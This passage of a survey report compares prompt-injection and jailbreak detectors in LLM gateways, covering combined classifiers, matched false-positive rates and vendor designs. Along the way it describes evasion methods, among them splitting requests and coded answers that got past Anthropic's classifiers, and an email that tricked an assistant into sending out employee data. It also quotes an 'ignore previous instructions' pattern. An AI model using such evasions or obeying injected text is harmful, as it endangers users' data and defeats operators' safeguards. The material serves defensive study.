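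Datta and Rajasekar also merged jailbreaks and injections into one class for these tests, because most benchmarks do not distinguish them. The results therefore cannot show whether the two outputs separate the categories correctly. Another benchmark, garak, supplied prompts for both training and testing, so the near-perfect F1 scores on it are little evidence of performance on new attacks.

### Comparing detectors at a matched FPR

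In many of these comparisons, the detection rate and the FPR change together, so it is unclear whether the combined detector distinguishes attacks better or just flags more prompts. Comparing the combined and single-model detectors at the same FPR resolves this, provided the thresholds were chosen on different prompts from those used in the comparison.

In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) apply a version of this method to their company's detector. Gate AI is a cascade whose first stage combines several classifiers, resolves about 90% of requests and sends the rest for further analysis. The median delay is 53 milliseconds, but for the slowest 5% of requests it is at least 571 milliseconds.

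The vendor tested the combined classifiers on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks, using a single threshold throughout, and reports a 95.4% detection rate at a 1.0% false positive rate. With a looser threshold, it reports 98.9% detection at a 4.2% false positive rate. Using a single threshold is good practice, since an operator usually cannot choose a new one for each kind of attack. But the preprint gives no results for the individual classifiers, so these figures do not show how much combining them helped.

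To compare Gate AI with a competitor, Goehausen and Sousa reset Gate AI's threshold so that its FPR on a dataset matches the competitor's published FPR. On deepset's injections, for example, they report an F1 of 88.7% for Gate AI and 82.3% for Lakera Guard, both at an FPR of 0.7%. Allowing Gate AI an FPR of 1.2% raises its F1 to 91.7%, a gain equal to nearly half of its lead over Lakera Guard at the matched FPR.

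The preprint discloses several weaknesses in these comparisons:

- The vendor chose each matched threshold on the prompts used to score it, which slightly flatters Gate AI.
- Only two of the seven comparisons with Lakera Guard match a published FPR. Three assume an FPR of 1% because Lakera's is unknown, and two measure false alarms themselves, so there is nothing to match.
- For other competitors, the results table shows a matched comparison only where the new threshold improves Gate AI's score.

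Gate AI was also trained on other prompts from the same benchmarks, whereas the competitors' scores come from outside tests of finished products. This difference may explain part of Gate AI's lead, and comparing the systems at the same false positive rate cannot correct for it.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system that protects Claude models against jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system combines a fine-tuned language model with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations at each token. The probe adds almost no computation because the protected model produces these activations anyway. The researchers compared the combination with its parts at the same refusal rate.

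The researchers tested the detectors on about 7,000 conversations from people who had tried to break earlier defences, and set each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe alone did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted average of the two did substantially better than either, while an average of two external classifiers did only modestly better than its members. The probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of the two external classifiers. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well, so that choice probably did not create the gain.

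The result supports combining models that use different information. However, this pair needs the activations, so only operators who run the model themselves can use it.

An earlier change to the system is more relevant to other gateways. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Testers got past both by spreading a harmful request over harmless-looking parts of a prompt, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced that first stage with the probe:

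| System | Computing cost, first row = 100% | Serious jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

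A serious jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. There were too few serious jailbreaks to rank the systems with confidence. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 of them on average, but if attempts were independent, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The protected models and parts of the testing programme also changed between systems.

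The final system refused 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial that ended on January 1, 2026. Some of the refused requests may have been real attacks, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. The first paper reported a 0.38-point rise in refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, but the newer paper reports only 0.073% for its own version of that design. The improvement on comparable traffic is therefore much smaller than the difference between 0.38 and 0.05 suggests. A gateway that screens for every kind of jailbreak and injection is also likely to produce more false alarms than one that screens for four kinds of weapon.

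The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier in the second row. Most of that saving depends on the probe and on newer, more efficient models. The third system is a better guide for an ordinary gateway because both of its stages are separate classifiers. It cut compute by a factor of 5.4, but the updated larger classifier accounts for a factor of 3, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8. Only about 10% of traffic reaches the larger classifier, but the saving is limited because the small classifier processes all traffic and uses a third as much compute as the larger one.

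### The combinations side by side

The rows use different tests and measures, so each result is comparable only with the single detector in its own row.

| What was combined | Best single detector | Combined result | FPR of the combination | Were the test data held out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini (Le and colleagues) | F1 0.880 | F1 0.896 | Not reported | Yes for the weights, no for the choice of pair |
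| GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and Haiku 4.5 (Le and colleagues) | F1 0.880 | F1 0.901 | Not reported | Yes for the weights, no for the choice of group |
| Three small networks (Neves and colleagues) | F1 0.667 | F1 0.714 | 53% | New prompts, but best threshold chosen on them |
| Linear classifier, encoders and attack library (Rao and colleagues) | 96.5% detection | 96.5% detection | At least 13.0% | Yes |
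| One encoder with two outputs (Datta and Rajasekar) | 91.7% detection at 4.4% FPR | 91.3% detection | 1.9% | Separate benchmark, built by the vendor |
| Probe and classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2 serious jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 | At most about 0.05% | Yes, new attempts and live traffic |
| Several classifiers in a cascade (Goehausen and Sousa) | Not reported | 95.4% detection, vendor's figure | 1.0% | Cross-validated on benchmarks also used for training |

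## What deployed gateways do, and what is known of their errors

Gateway makers document how their products decide whether to block a request, but most give no error rates. A gateway that blocks when any one detector fires will raise more false alarms than one that requires a second signal, but it will miss fewer attacks.

### Gateways in which one detector can block

Traefik's *From Regex to GPU* (2026) describes a gateway in which any single detector can block a request. The operator's own pattern rules and Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for personal data, run before the slower safety models from NVIDIA and IBM. These models run in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest. As soon as one blocks the request, the gateway cancels the others. This saves computation, but the operator can't see how often the models would have blocked the same requests.

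The design favours detection, and one careless rule can cause false alarms for the whole gateway. A sample rule from Traefik matches "ignore", followed by "previous", "above" or "prior", and then "instructions" or "prompt", with any text in between. It would block "Please ignore the typo in my previous message and rewrite the instructions for the printer."

Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* warns that five chained detectors, each 90% accurate, would block 41% of legitimate traffic, and advises keeping that share below 2%. The 41% figure assumes that the detectors' errors are independent.

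0DIN sells SusFactor, a classifier that scores prompts from 0 to 1 for signs of a jailbreak or injection. According to 0DIN's *API*, the hosted version splits a long prompt into chunks, scores each one and returns the highest score, so one chunk at 0.5 or above flags the whole prompt. This helps catch attacks but causes more false alarms on long documents. 0DIN's sample code for running the model locally reads only the first 512 tokens, so a threshold tuned with that code may not suit the hosted version.

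Google's Model Armor has separate filters for injections and jailbreaks, harmful content, personal data and malicious links. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists three confidence levels at which a filter can report a match, and the operator picks one for each category. In Apigee, Google's API gateway, the operator also writes the condition for blocking. *How Model Armor can help protect your AI apps from prompt injections* (Vageria, 2025) shows a condition that blocks when the injection and jailbreak filter reports a match. An operator could require matches from two filters instead, but the condition still couldn't combine weak evidence from several categories, because a match doesn't show how close the other filters came to their thresholds.

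Model Armor checks each prompt without the conversation history and doesn't decode Base64, hexadecimal or URL encoding. An operator who expects encoded attacks therefore has to decode the text before sending it to Model Armor.

### Gateways that use a second signal

Merge's *Prompt injection protection* describes its gateway's separate rules for direct and indirect injections. The gateway blocks a direct injection when a pattern-match score reaches 0.57. A classifier also scores the text, but its score appears only in alerts and metadata. A paraphrased attack that matches no pattern will therefore pass, however high the classifier scores it. Leaving the classifier out of the blocking decision keeps its false alarms from affecting users, but the patterns that Corll and Shire and Kim tested missed most attacks when used alone.

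To detect indirect injections, Merge checks for a high heuristic score, a close match to known attacks, and tool calls that depart from an expected structure. It blocks a request when at least two of these signals are present. If each signal appeared independently in 10% of harmless requests, Merge would block 2.8% of them, compared with 27.1% if one signal were enough. However, an attack that triggers only one signal gets through. Merge blocks before the model writes its first token, so the tool calls it checks are presumably those already in the conversation. If so, an irregular call can only reveal an injection that the model has already begun to follow.

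Cloudflare gives each prompt a score from 1 to 99, where a low score means a likely attack, and customers decide how to act on it. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* suggests blocking prompts that score below 20 to limit false alarms, or below 50 to catch more attacks. Customers can also combine the score with other signals. For example, one sample rule blocks a prompt that scores below 30 if the sender also looks like a bot.

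Cloudflare presents such combinations as a way to reduce false positives, and they do so compared with blocking every prompt that scores below 30. But a customer who already blocks scores below 20 and adds the sample rule will block more requests, because matching either rule is enough to block a request. The sample rule also doesn't block the same attack when a person types it by hand.

The bot signal comes from outside the text, so it may add more than another classifier would. Cloudflare can see it because its service sits in front of the application, not between the application and the model. *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (Cloudflare, 2026) argues that an injection attempt is more suspicious if the same IP address has been probing the login page. This is plausible, but Cloudflare doesn't measure how much the signal helps. It also acknowledges that false alarms can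 occur when it can't tell which field contains the prompt, because it then scans the entire request, including fields that the model may never receive.

### A threat score that follows the session

The open-source gateway llmproxy first rejects any request that contains one of 11 injection patterns, according to its developer, fabriziosalmi. The developer's guide, *Injection Scoring & Trajectory Detection*, describes the next stage, which turns pattern matches into a threat score and blocks requests above a threshold. The guide doesn't give the formula. If the score is a sum of the matches, several weak matches can together push a request over the threshold, and harmless writing about security is more likely to trigger a false alarm.

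The gateway also tracks the score over a session. In the guide's example, four turns score 0.2, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.6. Each turn passes, but the steady rise triggers an alert on the fourth. Testing for rising scores helps detect gradual attacks, but it can miss a session that stays at 0.5 throughout, which Corll's formula would block.

Blocked users of llmproxy see only a generic message, because the exact score would help an attacker find the threshold. Merge's gateway returns both the score and the threshold if the application requests them. Both values are useful for testing, but the application should not pass them on to its users.

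| Product | What causes a block | More likely error | Error rates in the maker's documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traefik | Any detector | False alarm | None |
| SusFactor | Highest chunk score reaches the threshold | False alarm, especially on long prompts | About 88% detection at 9% FPR |
| Model Armor | The operator's condition | Depends on the confidence level | Descriptions from "very low" to "high" risk |
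| Merge, direct | Pattern score | Missed attack | None |
| Merge, indirect | Any two of three signals | Missed attack | None |
| Cloudflare | The customer's rule | Depends on the rule | None |
| llmproxy | One of 11 patterns, or the threat score | False alarm | None |

### 0DIN's figures for its own detector

0DIN's *Performance* reports an 88% detection rate for JailbreakBench attacks. It gives SusFactor's false positive rate as 9%, compared with 23% for Llama Guard 3, 39% for a Mistral model and 45% for WildGuard. But 0DIN ran every system at a threshold of 0.5 without tuning, so it did not compare them at a matched false positive rate.

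0DIN is more open about false alarms than most vendors. In its calibration guide, it calculates that if 1% of requests are attacks, only about 1 in 11 flagged prompts is an attack, and it warns against automatic blocking at the default threshold without accounting for how rare attacks are. If only 0.1% of requests were attacks, about 1 in 100 flagged prompts would be an attack.

### From logging to blocking

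Vendors broadly agree that operators should first record detections without blocking anything. Merge calls this "alert" mode and Google calls it "inspect only". Cisco's *Tuning* starts with an "observe" phase before the operator tightens detection and adjusts the rules. Recording first lets operators find and correct false alarms before they affect users.

Cloudflare suggests logging prompts that score below 40, then raising the threshold if attacks are getting through. But an attack that scores 60 would not trigger that rule, so the operator also has to examine a sample of higher-scoring prompts to find missed attacks.

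**Different thresholds for different routes.** Cloudflare's customers can write a rule for a single path, and 0DIN recommends a strict threshold for critical paths and a looser one for customer-facing services. Separate thresholds make sense because a tool for security analysts will receive far more harmless prompts that look like attacks than a shop's support chat will. A caller who could choose the route could choose the one with the weakest settings, so Merge lets a project named in the request tighten the organisation's settings but not loosen them. Google's "floor settings" similarly set a minimum for every team.

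Merge lets operators write an allowlist of patterns for harmless text that resembles an attack, such as security research or spam that a user wants to summarise. The gateway skips any part of the prompt that matches. This can remove a recurring false alarm without changing the threshold for everyone, but an attack in a matching part goes unchecked. Merge ignores patterns so broad that they match ordinary text, and it lists the skipped parts in its metadata. Limiting an allowlist to one project reduces the risk further. A gateway could instead lower the score of matching text, so that strong evidence could still cause a block.

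**Human review.** 0DIN suggests allowing prompts that score below 0.5, sending those with middling scores to reviewers, and automatically blocking only those with the highest scores, such as above 0.9. But it also says that most of SusFactor's scores are close to 0 or 1, and that a very low false-positive rate requires a threshold near 0.99. Many false alarms may therefore score above 0.9 and never reach a reviewer. The operator can check this on labelled traffic, and 0DIN advises repeating such checks every quarter and after each model update. Google recommends giving users a way to report wrongly blocked content, which helps count false alarms but not missed attacks.

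When a classifier times out or is down, the gateway must either let the request through unchecked (fail open) or reject it (fail closed). Merge fails open by default. Traefik fails closed, and it rejects the request if any of its parallel models returns an error. If four such models each failed independently on 0.1% of requests, the gateway would reject about 4,000 requests per million because of errors alone.

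Cloudflare's gateway waits at most two seconds for its detectors of personal data and unsafe topics, then uses whichever results have arrived, according to Radwan and Deschamps in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*. TrueFoundry, another gateway vendor, advises operators to start with logging, then move to blocking that ignores detector errors, and only then to blocking that fails closed, which also rejects requests when a detector fails. Operators who fail open, letting those requests through, should at least record every skipped check, because an overloaded detector could otherwise leave the application unprotected without anyone noticing.

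### What outsiders have measured

Outside tests mostly cover individual detectors. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 of them on the text that an AI agent receives from its tools. Liu ran, without a language model, the tool calls that solve each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The results contained no attacks, so every alarm was false. A task counted as blocked if the detector flagged any of its harmless tool results. Liu then planted attacks in the data and ran the same calls again.

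| Detector | FPR on AgentDojo | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo: detection at 1% FPR | τ-bench: detection at 1% FPR | BIPIA: detection at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
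| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave the harmless tool output "Password updated." a score of 1.00. It flagged about 30% of such outputs, which blocked about 60% of tasks because one task often needs several tool calls.

Detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo usually also raised many on τ-bench. The rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. Detection rates were much less consistent, with a correlation of 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between AgentDojo and BIPIA.

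Liu attributes much of this to the form of the training data. PIGuard was trained on 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, which helps explain its 95.1% on that benchmark. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. Inside tool results, it caught 52.1% of these attacks and 55.8% of the others, so training on the attacks' wording brought no visible benefit. A composite score tuned on users' messages may fail in the same way on tool results, which supports Merge's decision to give the two separate settings.

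The detection rates are somewhat optimistic because Liu used fixed attacks that didn't adapt to the detectors, and chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used to measure it.

Unit 42 tested three unnamed cloud platforms and found that the attacks their guardrails missed often used role-play or indirect requests.

No operator appears to have published both the false alarm rate and the missed attack rate of a composite score on live gateway traffic. GovTech reported its judge's errors only on a test set, and Anthropic's production figure for its probe and classifier covers only refusals. The closest figures that include both kinds of error come from Anthropic's two-stage check on coding agents, which judges actions rather than prompts. False alarms fell from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real cases, while misses rose from 6.6% to 17% of 52, according to figures quoted in mbgsec (2026).

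### Whether a filter can be the main protection for an agent

If an agent can send email or issue refunds, one missed injection may be enough to cause harm. *AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026), written for the gateway company Zuplo, argues that a filter that catches 95% of attacks only delays an attacker who can keep trying. It recommends relying mainly on fixed limits on what the agent can do, which still apply when the model follows an injected instruction. For example, the operator can expose only the necessary tools, restrict where data can go and make each access token valid at a single server. Zuplo sells such controls, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

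The evidence that repeated attempts are dangerous comes from Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, as cited by nate. About 0.1% of injections succeeded on a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, which is less than the roughly 9.5% expected from 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each. These figures measure the model's own defences. A gateway's classifier may do worse, since it usually has to be smaller and faster.

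OpenAI's objection to filters applies even if the attacker tries only once. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch such attacks, though it gives no detection rates. In one example, an ordinary-looking work email asked an assistant to find an employee's details and submit them to an outside system, and claimed that the assistant had permission. The attack worked in 50% of tests with a particular user request. The text alone doesn't show that the claim of permission was false, so a filter would need other information to recognize the attack.

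OpenAI therefore also limits what a deceived agent can do. If ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check can block the transfer or show the user the information and ask for confirmation.

Fixed limits have gaps too. An agent that answers new customers must be able to write to unfamiliar addresses, and an injection can exploit actions the agent is allowed to take. The Decoder reported in December 2025 that OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees against prompt injection "challenging". A filter can still stop some attacks that use only permitted actions.

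nate accepts that filters also reduce the number of attacks the other defences have to stop. A filter that catches 90% of 1,000 attempts leaves 100 for them. Its alarms can also reveal an attacker who sends many variations. This works better for direct attacks than for indirect ones, where the account behind the request usually belongs to the victim and the operator has to trace the document or web page that contained the injection. A single well-written email may trigger no alarm.

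A detector can be useful without blocking anything. In the automatic mode of its coding agent, Anthropic scans tool results for injections and adds a warning to suspicious ones before the agent reads them. The agent can still use a result flagged by mistake, so a false alarm need not end the task. An operator can therefore set a lower threshold for this kind of detector than for a filter that blocks.
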